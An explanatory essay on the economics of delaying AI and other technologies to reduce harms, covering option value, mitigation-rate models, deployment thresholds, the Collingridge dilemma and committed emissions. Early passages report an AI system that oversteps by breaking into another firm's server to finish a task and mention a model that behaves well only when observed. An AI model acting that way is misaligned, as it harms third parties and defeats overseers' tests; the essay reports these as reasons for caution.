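# Delaying a Large-Scale Technology to Gain Time to Reduce Its Harms

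## The basic ideas behind delaying a technology

Delaying a technology means holding back its development or release, or letting it grow more slowly than it could, in the hope that people will cope with it better later. Drug regulators routinely do this by requiring trials before a drug is sold. People have proposed delaying artificial intelligence since at least 2023, and the heads of some leading AI companies took up the idea in 2026. Supporters of delay argue mainly that in the meantime people may learn how dangerous the technology is and may make it less dangerous.

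Suppose a company has finished an AI system that can work on a computer for days without supervision, and could release it today or a year from today. Its researchers worry that the system, when stuck, will sometimes do things nobody authorised, such as breaking into another firm's server to finish a task. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

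During the year, testers might find out how often the system oversteps. This gives the company information but leaves the system exactly as dangerous as it was. Or engineers might retrain the system so that it oversteps less often, while other firms patch the servers it could have broken into. These changes are mitigation, which means any change that makes the technology itself, or the world's exposure to it, less harmful, so finding out how harmful the technology is does not count.

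A delay may also achieve nothing useful. The testers repeat tests they have already run, the engineers work on something else, and the public goes a year without the system's benefits. That can be a serious loss. In an essay that argues for slowing down, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

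In practice, information and mitigation overlap, since an engineer can rarely fix a fault that nobody has found. The distinction is still useful because the two justify delay under different conditions.

### The terms of the problem

The *technology level* is how far people have developed or deployed a technology. An AI assistant with a billion users is at a higher level than the same assistant with a thousand testers. The *technology state* is whether the technology is harmful or beneficial on balance at a given time, and it's possible that nobody knows which. A sleeping pill that will turn out to damage the liver is in the harmful state from its first day on sale.

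Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, build a model from these two ingredients in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). At level zero, the technology brings society neither benefit nor harm. As the level increases, the net benefit to society rises in the good state and falls in the bad state. If everyone knew the state, society would take the technology as far as possible in the good state and not start in the bad one. The decision is hard because society has to choose a level without knowing the state.

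*Irreversibility*, meaning that the level can go up but not down again, or only with great difficulty, makes that choice harder. A company that publishes the files of an AI model cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the strict version, in which the level never falls. In practice, irreversibility is more a matter of degree. A company can switch off a system that runs on its own servers, though by then its customers may have rebuilt their work around it.

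*Discounting*, the practice of counting later benefits for less than present ones, accounts for the downside of waiting. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 100 that arrives a year from now counts as 90 today.

People can learn about a technology in two ways. *Learning by waiting* means getting information as time passes at a fixed technology level. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, giving it to more people will not shorten the five years. *Learning by doing* means getting information that comes only from raising the level, as when a company first sees a one-in-a-million failure after its product has millions of users. Some facts require both kinds of learning. For example, detecting a side effect that is both rare and slow to appear requires a trial that is both large and long.

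Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the two sources are also not independent, because new information can change the meaning of old information. If a company discovers at large scale that its system behaves well only when observed, it will have to reinterpret the results of all the reassuring tests it ran at small scale.

Learning by waiting also requires the technology to stay at one level long enough to study it. In a post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks), Anthropic (2026) described supporting an extensive laboratory trial of how much biological danger its models posed. The results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

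For a single catastrophe, the *hazard rate* is a more natural measure than a simple division into harmful and beneficial. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for ten years gives a chance of about 9.6 per cent that the catastrophe occurs within the decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development may raise the risk per period in the short run and yet lower the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, partly because the world then spends less time at each technology level. If they are right, slowing development can increase the total chance of catastrophe even if it lowers the risk in each year.

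### When information is worth waiting for

An example with two dates and invented numbers shows what waiting can and cannot do. The company can release its system now or a year from now. A beneficial system yields 10 units of benefit every year from its release onwards, and a harmful one does 15 units of damage every year. The company puts the chance that the system is harmful at 30 per cent and uses a discount factor of 0.9. A yearly stream of 10 is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total, and a yearly stream of −15 is worth −150. So releasing now is worth

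0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

If nothing happens during the year, waiting pushes the whole stream back by a year and lowers its value by 2.5, from 25 to 22.5.

Now suppose that the testers will know for certain by the end of the year whether the system is beneficial. The company will release it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. The increase from 22.5 comes entirely from the 30 per cent of cases in which the company withholds a system it would otherwise have released.

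Information is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision, so weaker evidence may be worth nothing. Suppose the tests will move the company's estimate of the danger from 30 per cent to either 25 or 35 per cent, with equal probability. Even at 35 per cent, release is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 150 = 12.5, which is better than never releasing. The company will therefore go ahead whatever the tests show, and waiting will still be worth only 22.5.

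(This does not mean that the news must be conclusive. A test that catches one harmful system in ten, and never raises a false alarm, brings the value of waiting to 26.55, just enough to beat releasing now. The bar is low here because the year is cheap.)

The case for waiting also depends on the release being irreversible. If the company could withdraw the system at no cost, and the same news would arrive in either case, it should release now. It would gain the expected benefit of the first year (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5) and withdraw the system if the news was bad. Releasing now would then be worth 65.5, compared with 63 for waiting. Waiting for information is worthwhile only when going ahead would remove an option that the company may later want.

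Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its *option value*. In the example it is 40.5, the difference between waiting with the freedom to act on the news (63) and waiting with the release already decided (22.5).

The idea goes back to two 1974 papers on the environment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, starts from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had "treated a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". A planner who made that mistake in the company's case would replace the uncertain damage with its average, compare 25 with 22.5, and release at once. According to a course reading list at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, Arrow and Fisher found that the irreversible conversion of land or other natural resources that people enjoy should go more slowly when their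 future value is uncertain. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* made a similar argument and called it the irreversibility effect. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* later stressed that the conditions are ordinary, since firms cannot recover most of their investment spending and are not forced to invest today.

The effect holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the company's. But according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it can fail in more general settings, for instance when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

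### Waiting in order to reduce the harm

In all of this the state is fixed, and waiting only helps someone learn what the wild land is worth or whether the system is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat AI the same way for most of their paper, but in a two-paragraph section they add that going slowly also "buys time for us to mitigate potential harms of the technology". They have in mind laws and economic policies, which take time to put in place, and technical remedies such as AI safety research or vaccines. In their model, the bad state turns into the good one at some rate, and they assume that this rate is never higher at a larger scale than at a smaller one. This assumption matters a great deal, and they offer no evidence for it. Their subject is learning, and they include mitigation to show that their results can accommodate it.

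They describe the wish to buy time as widespread among frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced systems, and cite policy documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents differ slightly from this description. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system with dangerous capabilities, and for the most dangerous class it also requires them during development. Anthropic's policy began with similar if-then commitments, which slow a company down only when its safeguards are not ready in time.

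The explicit argument about time came later, in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the text. The employees asked for the tools to slow down but deliberately did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development so that society has time "to harden" around new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman's version is purely mitigation, because society would use the time to become less vulnerable and the AI need not change at all.

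On Amodei's account, a delay of the same length can be worth little at one date and a lot at another. He thinks that in 2023 there was no good answer to the sceptic's question, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them to solve the problems of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had come to believe that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is like a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because people's choices change the risk.

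Critics who share that premise can still disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

In the two-date example, suppose the testers learn nothing during the year, but the engineers have a one-in-three chance of turning a harmful system into a beneficial one, and nobody can tell whether they have succeeded. The chance that the system is harmful falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150) = 45, compared with 25 for releasing at once and never repairing anything. The company will release the system at the end of the year in any case. Mitigation can therefore justify a delay even when nothing that happens during the delay could change the decision, whereas information can justify a delay only if it might change the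 decision.

But 25 is the right figure for comparison only if release ends the repairs. If the engineers have the same one-in-three chance of success while the system is in use, releasing now yields 2.5 in the first year and the same 45 after that, for a total of 47.5. Waiting is then the worse choice, because the reduction in harm would have come anyway. (If the first year's expected result were negative, waiting would be better simply because it kept the system away from people during the repairs.) Waiting can also be better if release makes repair harder, perhaps because copies of the system have spread out of the engineers' reach. In this example, if the first year is the only chance to make the repair, waiting is better when release cuts the chance of repair from 33 per cent to below about 30. The case for delay as a way of reducing harm thus depends on an easily overlooked comparison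 between the reduction that waiting itself brings and the reduction that would have come anyway.

It is hard to judge from the outside how much a delay itself helps when a company makes other safety changes at the same time. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work, as part of its push for a higher standard of safety. It could have taken either step without the other. If the model turns out safer, some of the improvement will be due to the extra people, and the delay alone might have achieved little.

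Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers, or automatic filters, that detect attempts at misuse. This delay was tied to a specific repair. But the engineers might have finished the better filters on the same day even if the models had already been on sale. In that case, the pause prevented exposure to the models for a time but did not speed up the repair.

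## The mitigation rate and the value of waiting

How much a delay reduces harm depends on how fast people make the technology safer while they hold it back and how fast they would do so if it were already in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent both speeds with the *mitigation rate*, λ(l,t), which is the chance per unit of time that a harmful technology becomes beneficial, given that it is at level l on date t.

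At a mitigation rate of 0.20 a year, a harmful technology has about an 18 per cent chance of turning beneficial within a year, and the change takes five years on average. If the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 30 per cent, it falls to 24.6 per cent after one year, 20.1 after two and 16.5 after three. Waiting has diminishing returns even though the rate is constant, because less risk remains each year. The first year removes 5.4 percentage points and the third removes 3.6.

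Because λ(l,t) depends on t, the mitigation rate can change over calendar time. For example, if the main remedy is a law that takes effect in two years, the rate may be close to zero until then. In that case, a one-year delay achieves almost nothing, while a three-year delay may achieve a lot.

λ is "weakly decreasing in l", the level, so it can fall or stay constant as scale increases, but it never rises. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe this as harms being harder to mitigate at large scales, but strictly that is true only if the rate falls. A constant rate gives a much weaker case for delay.

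### What a single rate leaves out

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a repair either turns a harmful technology into a beneficial one or does nothing. Much real mitigation is partial, as when a filter blocks half of all attempts at misuse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) represents partial progress as a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of a catastrophe. Each equal addition to the stock halves the remaining danger. Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. In this scenario, the most advanced AI model would, without protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17. At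 that rate, a three-month delay would fairly dependably halve the danger, whereas in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model it would give a small chance of a complete repair.

The single rate also covers only change from harmful to beneficial, although harms can grow while people wait. Early safety research can lose part of its value by the time later models arrive, a possibility Gan allows for. Other people can also obtain the technology in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a laboratory deciding whether to publish the files of a model useful to both attackers and defenders. Withholding the files delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. Sophisticated attackers may steal the files, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. In the baseline, Commey assumes that these attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate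 substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43.

The laboratory can give selected defenders the model early, but this head start only works if they finish putting their protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders need a year on average and the laboratory publishes after a year, Commey's figure for the attackers gives the defenders about a 44 per cent chance of finishing in time. If the laboratory never published, that chance would rise only to 51 per cent, because the attackers could still find a substitute first. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology at level zero does no harm, but in Commey's, attackers can still do harm with a substitute while the laboratory holds its own model at level zero.

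Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave out effort. They make the rate depend only on level and date, but it also depends on how many people work on the problem and with what resources. Gan compares two pauses in which a laboratory stops trying to build more capable models. In the first, it also stops its safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In the second, it moves the freed computing power into safety research. The pauses look alike from the outside, but the first adds nothing to the laboratory's safety knowledge, however long it lasts.

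### When to deploy

Koh and Sanguanmoo keep λ general and do not work through an example. A simple example with invented numbers shows how λ affects the decision.

A company can deploy a technology fully or not at all, and cannot withdraw it afterwards. In the good state the technology brings a benefit of g a year, and in the bad state it does damage of d a year. The mitigation rate is λ0 before deployment and λ1 after it. The company puts the probability of the bad state at p and discounts the future at a yearly rate r. It never receives news about the state, so p falls only because repairs may have succeeded.

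A technology that is beneficial from the start is worth g/r. A harmful one falls short of this by g + d in every year until someone repairs it, because the public suffers the damage and also misses the benefit. If that shortfall lasted for ever, its present value would be (g + d)/r. The chance of repair shortens it, and has the same effect on the sum as a higher discount rate, so the shortfall is worth (g + d)/(r + λ1). Deploying now is therefore worth

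g/r − p(g + d)/(r + λ1).

If the company instead waits t years, p shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ0·t) and discounting shrinks everything by e^(−r·t). Seen from today, the plan is worth

e^(−r·t) · g/r − e^(−(r + λ0)·t) · p(g + d)/(r + λ1).

Waiting a little longer makes both terms smaller. The loss on the first term, measured at the date the company has reached, is g per year. The saving on the second is r + λ0 times the expected shortfall that remains. Early on, if p is high, the saving is larger. It shrinks as p falls, and the two are equal when p reaches

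p* = [g/(g + d)] × (r + λ1)/(r + λ0).

This is the *deployment threshold*, the highest probability of the bad state at which deploying now is better than waiting. The company waits while p is above p* and deploys when p falls to p*, which takes ln(p/p*)/λ0 years.

The formula has two parts. The first, g/(g + d), is the probability at which the expected benefit and the expected damage of a year's use are equal. A company that considered only the current year would deploy at that point. The second fraction corrects for the effect of deployment on later repairs. It is below 1 if deployment slows them, above 1 if deployment speeds them up, and 1 if deployment makes no difference.

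Now let g = 1, d = 4, r = 0.05 and λ0 = 0.20, with p starting at 0.30. The expected benefit and damage of a year's use cancel at p = 0.20. At p = 0.30, a year's use is expected to do more harm than good, with a net value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The table gives the results for four values of λ1.

| Mitigation rate after deployment (λ1) | Deployment threshold (p*) | Best wait | Value of deploying now | Value of the best plan |
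|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 years | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6.6 years | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 10.1 years | −10.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | none | 16.7 | 16.7 |

If repairs continue at the same rate after deployment (λ1 = 0.20), the company waits two years and deploys when a year of use stops being harmful on average. Waiting gains it about half a unit.

If deployment cuts the mitigation rate by three quarters, to 0.05, the company waits 6.6 years. For the last 4.6 of those years, the product would on average do more good than harm if deployed, but the company holds it back because deployment would slow mitigation so much.

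If repairs stop at deployment, whatever danger remains is permanent. Deploying immediately is then worse than never deploying, but the technology is still worth having after a ten-year wait. Even a much smaller drop in the repair rate, with λ1 at 0.15 instead of 0.20, lengthens the best wait from 2.0 to 3.1 years.

### Mitigation that would have happened anyway

In the 6.6-year case, the probability of harm falls from 30 to 8 per cent during the wait, but the delay causes only about 14 points of that 22-point fall. If the company had deployed on the first day, repairs at the slower rate would still have lowered the probability by roughly 8 points, to about 21.6 per cent, over the same period.

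Waiting is worth 6.5 more than deploying at once, and this gain divides in the same way. Of this, 1.6 comes from keeping the technology out of use during years when it would have done net harm. The remaining 4.9 comes from the lower probability of harm afterwards, and it exists only because deployment slows mitigation. If mitigation were equally fast before and after deployment, this second part would be zero, because all the mitigation would have happened anyway. The company would then gain only by sparing the public the net harm done in the meantime.

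A high mitigation rate is therefore not in itself a reason for a long delay. If both rates double to 0.40, the threshold stays at 0.20 and the best wait shrinks to one year. People who argue for delay often say that safety researchers could achieve much more with extra time, which is a claim about λ0. The length of a justified delay depends at least as much on λ1, and on whether the rate falls with scale, which is an empirical question.

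Similarly, the discount rate r affects the threshold only if deployment changes the speed of repair. Otherwise, a patient company deploys at the same point as an impatient one. With λ1 = 0.05, lowering r to 0.01 lengthens the wait to 8.3 years, and raising it to 0.10 shortens it to 5.5 years. A patient company waits longer because it cares more about the harm that slow repairs would leave in place for decades.

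Irreversibility turns out to matter less here than it does for information. In this example no news ever arrives and the probability of harm only falls, so a company that has deployed at the right time never has a reason to withdraw. If it could withdraw at no cost, and repairs then returned to their old speed, it would still deploy on the same day. The wait comes from the slowdown in repair. (Irreversibility may of course be what causes the slowdown, for instance when nobody can recall the copies that need fixing.)

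Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines *quasi-option value* as the value that the prospect of news adds to a decision to postpone, such as the 40.5 units in the earlier two-date example. *Pure postponement value* is what postponement adds when no news will come. Mensink and Requate introduced this split in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), after another economist had argued that two established definitions of option value were the same. They showed that one definition covers only the value of news, while the other also includes the gain or loss from postponement itself. In the 6.6-year case, the quasi-option value is zero and the whole gain of 6.5 is pure postponement value. Traeger notes that pure postponement value can be negative, because postponing a good project without learning anything is a loss.

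### Models in which repair ends at deployment

Some models of AI risk assume that λ1 is zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work. The probability that the system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment. With no research, disaster is almost certain. Once someone deploys, the system is either aligned or causes a catastrophe that ruins both countries, and further research can't change the outcome. In the example above, this means p = 1 and λ1 = 0, and the best wait would be about 16 years if the other numbers stayed the same.

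The assumption is convenient for Tan's subject, the rivalry between the two countries. But in a formula of this kind, the whole reduction in risk comes from waiting. That seems right for a permanent loss of human control, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. It fits badly with harms such as fraud or faulty advice, where a developer can keep correcting its product while people use it. The same technology can pose both kinds of danger, and then no single λ1 describes it. A company might reasonably want a long delay for the first kind and hardly any for the second.

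Older work on how firms buy machinery applies the same logic to waiting for better technology rather than safer technology. A firm that buys a furnace this year still has the old one when an improved model comes out. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models of this choice. In one of them, by Farzin and colleagues, a firm that can adopt only once waits until the technology is well past the point at which buying it would be profitable. Doraszelski later showed that a firm also waits beyond that point if it can switch technologies a limited number of times. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2 per cent of the country's steel capacity by 1968 and 80 per cent by 1980. Doraszelski suggests that firms were waiting for a sufficiently advanced version,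 though Hoppe's survey also covers other causes of delay, such as uncertainty about profits and the behaviour of rivals.

An installed technology may capture none of the later improvement, like a furnace, all of it, like software that updates itself every night, or some share in between. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to install an AI system while AI keeps improving. The installed system captures only a share of the later improvement, depending on how easily the firm can swap one model for another. If running the system teaches the firm nothing it could not learn otherwise, faster expected progress favours waiting whenever that share is smaller than the probability that the firm will want to adopt later. For example, if the firm is 80 per cent likely to adopt next year, news of faster progress is a reason to wait if a system installed today would capture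 half of the improvement, but a reason to install now if it would capture 90 per cent.

Tewari's share plays much the same role as the ratio of λ1 to λ0, and a firm can partly choose that share through the design of its system. The same applies to safety, where a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, monitors its use and can correct it overnight has a higher λ1 than one that publishes the model's files. In the numerical example, raising λ1 from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts the best wait from 6.6 years to 3.1 and raises the plan's value from 11.5 to 13.7. Preparing to make repairs after release can therefore replace part of a delay, if the preparations work and do not themselves take years.

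### When use speeds up repair

The last row of the table reverses the premise by assuming that repairs go twice as fast after deployment as before it (λ1 = 0.40). The threshold then rises to 0.36, so with p at 0.30 the company should deploy at once, even though the technology is expected to do net harm at first. The expected loss over the first year is about 0.23 units, but the probability of harm falls to 20.1 per cent by the end of the year, compared with 24.6 per cent if the company had waited. Deploying now is worth 16.7, and deploying a year later is worth 16.4. With these numbers, immediate deployment is best whenever λ1 is at least 0.325.

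This case is easy to imagine, although Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption rules it out. Some faults appear only in ordinary use, and sales revenue pays for the engineers who fix them. However, the calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who experiences them. Harm to people in the first year leads to repairs that mostly benefit later users, and the people harmed may never have agreed to this.

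The company should also deploy immediately if nobody works on safety during the delay, so that λ0 is zero, and λ1 is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.40, and deploying is better because slow repairs are better than none. Gan's pause in which all the computing power goes to customers comes close to this case if nobody outside the laboratory works on safety either.

A more awkward problem for the assumption is that the technology level covers both development and deployment, which may affect the mitigation rate in opposite ways. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) divides the time before launch into a period before the dangerous system exists and a period when it exists but has not been deployed. During the first, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it, test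 it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and slow as the tractable problems run out.

If this is right, the mitigation rate rises with development and may still fall with deployment. Amodei's view that extra time would have been worth little in 2023 also implies that the rate rises with development. The best policy then looks quite different from a uniform slowdown. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner, and then pause before launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the lengths of his phases are assumptions, and the advice depends on a developer actually stopping once it has the finished system.

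Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, with the longest delays in between. The threshold formula gives the same pattern if repairs end at deployment (λ1 = 0) and the technology is worth deploying even without them. With p at 0.15, the best delay is 2.4 years when λ0 is 0.02, because waiting achieves so little. It rises to 8.1 years when λ0 is 0.10, then drops to 2.8 years when λ0 is 1.0, because the danger falls so quickly. The pattern disappears if the initial danger is too high for deployment without repairs to be worthwhile. With p at 0.30, the best delay keeps growing as progress slows, and with no progress the company never deploys.

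### Scaling up gradually

Few technologies go from no use to full use in one day. But if the mitigation rate is the same at every level of use, and benefits and harms grow in proportion to use, the company should still make the change in a single step, because every additional user brings an expected loss while p is above 0.20 and an expected gain once p is below that.

Gradual growth becomes worthwhile when the mitigation rate falls as scale increases. Expanding then adds the benefits and harms of the extra use, but it also slows repairs to the entire technology, including the part already in use. Slower repairs do more harm when p is high, because there is still a lot to repair. As p falls, the slowdown matters less, so the best scale for the company gradually increases.

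Suppose a limited release brings a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harms of full deployment, and leaves the mitigation rate at 0.20, while full deployment cuts the rate to 0.05. The company should begin the limited release after 2.0 years, when use starts to do more good than harm on average, and deploy fully after 6.9 years. Without the limited release, it would deploy fully after 6.6 years. The limited release slightly postpones full deployment because waiting forgoes fewer benefits when some people already have them.

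The right sequence depends on the stage at which the mitigation rate drops. The rate may hold steady while a company serves a thousand customers, or even a million, from its own servers, and then collapse when the company publishes the model's files. In that case the company can expand early and wait just before publication. But if the first release already causes most of the drop, keeping that release small offers little protection. One leaked copy of a model can be enough, since whoever has it can make more. The choice is then close to all or nothing again, even though the number of users grows slowly.

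A small release may also speed up repairs, because its users report faults that the company's testers missed. It can then be worth starting while p is still above 0.20, despite the expected loss. Tewari reaches a similar conclusion about pilot projects, which in that model cost money and earn nothing but leave the firm better prepared to deploy later. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that preparation exceeds the pilot's cost. If the technology is dangerous, the preparation must be worth more than the money spent and the harm to people in the pilot combined, and the company must be able to keep the pilot small. If customers or rivals turn the pilot into a full deployment before the repairs are done, the company ends up with the lower mitigation rate it was trying to avoid.

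## Whether harms become harder to reduce as a technology spreads

The assumption that repair never gets faster with scale resembles an argument David Collingridge made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument.

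The dilemma combines the claims that knowledge of the harm grows with scale and that the power to act on it shrinks. Only the second supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption about the mitigation rate, but a repair usually requires both knowledge and power. In an invented example, people running a pilot project have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a fault within a year and an 80 per cent chance of correcting it once they have, so the chance of a repair that year is 8 per cent. At moderate scale the two figures are 40 and 60 per cent, which gives a 24 per cent chance of repair. At full scale they are 90 and 15 per cent, which gives 13.5 per cent. Both of Collingridge's claims hold throughout, yet the mitigation rate rises before it falls. If people knew about the fault from the start, the rate would fall at each step.

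In Collingridge's account of what makes control difficult, the *control cost* of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he expected this cost to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units and expensive, specialised infrastructure, and studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle as examples. These features matter more in his account than the number of users. A system of many small units leaves more options open, so a million small machines may be easier to correct than three large dams.

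### Equipment that lasts for decades

Long-lived equipment slows efforts to reduce a technology's harms, and energy infrastructure provides good measurements of this effect. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much carbon dioxide would come from the power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment that burned fossil fuel in 2018. The estimate assumed that owners would run this equipment as they had in the past, which meant 40 years for a power plant and 15 for a car. The total was 658 billion tonnes. At the time, the world could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have a 50 to 66 per cent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Power plants that companies had proposed or were already building would add 188 billion tonnes.

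These totals depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018. But the industrial equipment would go on to emit 162 billion tonnes, and all transport equipment only 64 billion, because vehicles last about a third as long. Depending on the assumed lifetimes and intensity of use of power plants and industrial equipment, the overall total ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes.

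This is strong evidence that a harm can be hard to reduce once people have installed the equipment that causes it, but weaker evidence that the mitigation rate falls as the technology spreads. If power plants last 40 years and companies build them at a steady pace, 2.5 per cent of them wear out each year, whether there are a hundred plants or ten thousand. The rate drops when a company builds each plant, because until then it can change the design on paper. After that, the rate stays the same as the number of plants grows.

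But the speed of growth matters. When a country builds most of its plants within a few years, few of them are near retirement. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11.1 years old in China and 39.6 years old in the United States. A slower expansion would have left China with fewer young plants and more chances to choose other sources of electricity.

Owners can also retire equipment early. Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial equipment accounted for more than three quarters of the committed emissions, but less than a quarter of the value of all the equipment they studied. That is roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of carbon dioxide, although owners would also have to pay for replacements. Long-lived equipment therefore makes it more expensive to reduce harm quickly, though in this case the added cost may not be very high.

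*Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* put the chance of staying below 1.5°C at 64 per cent if owners phased out carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life, starting at the end of 2018. Waiting until 2030 to start would lower the chance considerably, even if owners then retired equipment faster. The phase-out did not happen, and Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) projected record fossil fuel emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for that year, with 170 billion tonnes left in the budget for 1.5°C. This happened because people kept choosing to build and run carbon-intensive equipment, not because the existing equipment made it physically unavoidable.

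### Users, industries and researchers

Users of a social media platform would have little equipment to replace if they left, but they may be unable to leave one at a time. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question, but supposing that the other participating students at the university would also be paid to leave. Finally, they asked whether each student would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participants leave, including that student. They promised to carry out the large-scale deactivation if they recruited two thirds of the students at the university.

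In later figures from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, TikTok users valued their own access at $55 on average when others stayed and $39 when fewer others on campus used it. But they would pay $24 to have the platform switched off for everyone. In the 2023 draft, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were better off without the platform. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, users wanted the product to exist, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies probably does not explain the result.

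Scale creates this problem, since nobody fears missing out on a platform that nobody else uses. As a platform grows, quitting individually becomes a less effective remedy. But growth may not weaken a collective remedy, which the users in this experiment would have welcomed. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment on a proposed American ban of TikTok, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok together than if they left alone. Each user would therefore lose less from a ban than from quitting alone. The mitigation rate would depend on how long collective action takes to organise, which neither experiment measured.

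Companies and workers who profit from a technology may resist such action. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that they often have an advantage because an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on the public at large. By the time regulators act, an industry has a great deal to lose and is organised to defend its interests. It can also exploit honest scientific disagreement about a newly discovered harm.

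A few experts can also hold back a whole field. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The people who know most about a technology early on are often those who work with it, and their errors can last as long as regulators rely on them.

However, the *UCLA Law Review* article also says that advocates of regulation often lose "in the first round or two" but find it easier to win as the activity grows and its harm becomes too large to dismiss. Growth therefore strengthens both the industry and the argument for regulating it. The article argues from cases and does not measure either effect, so it does not show which is usually stronger.

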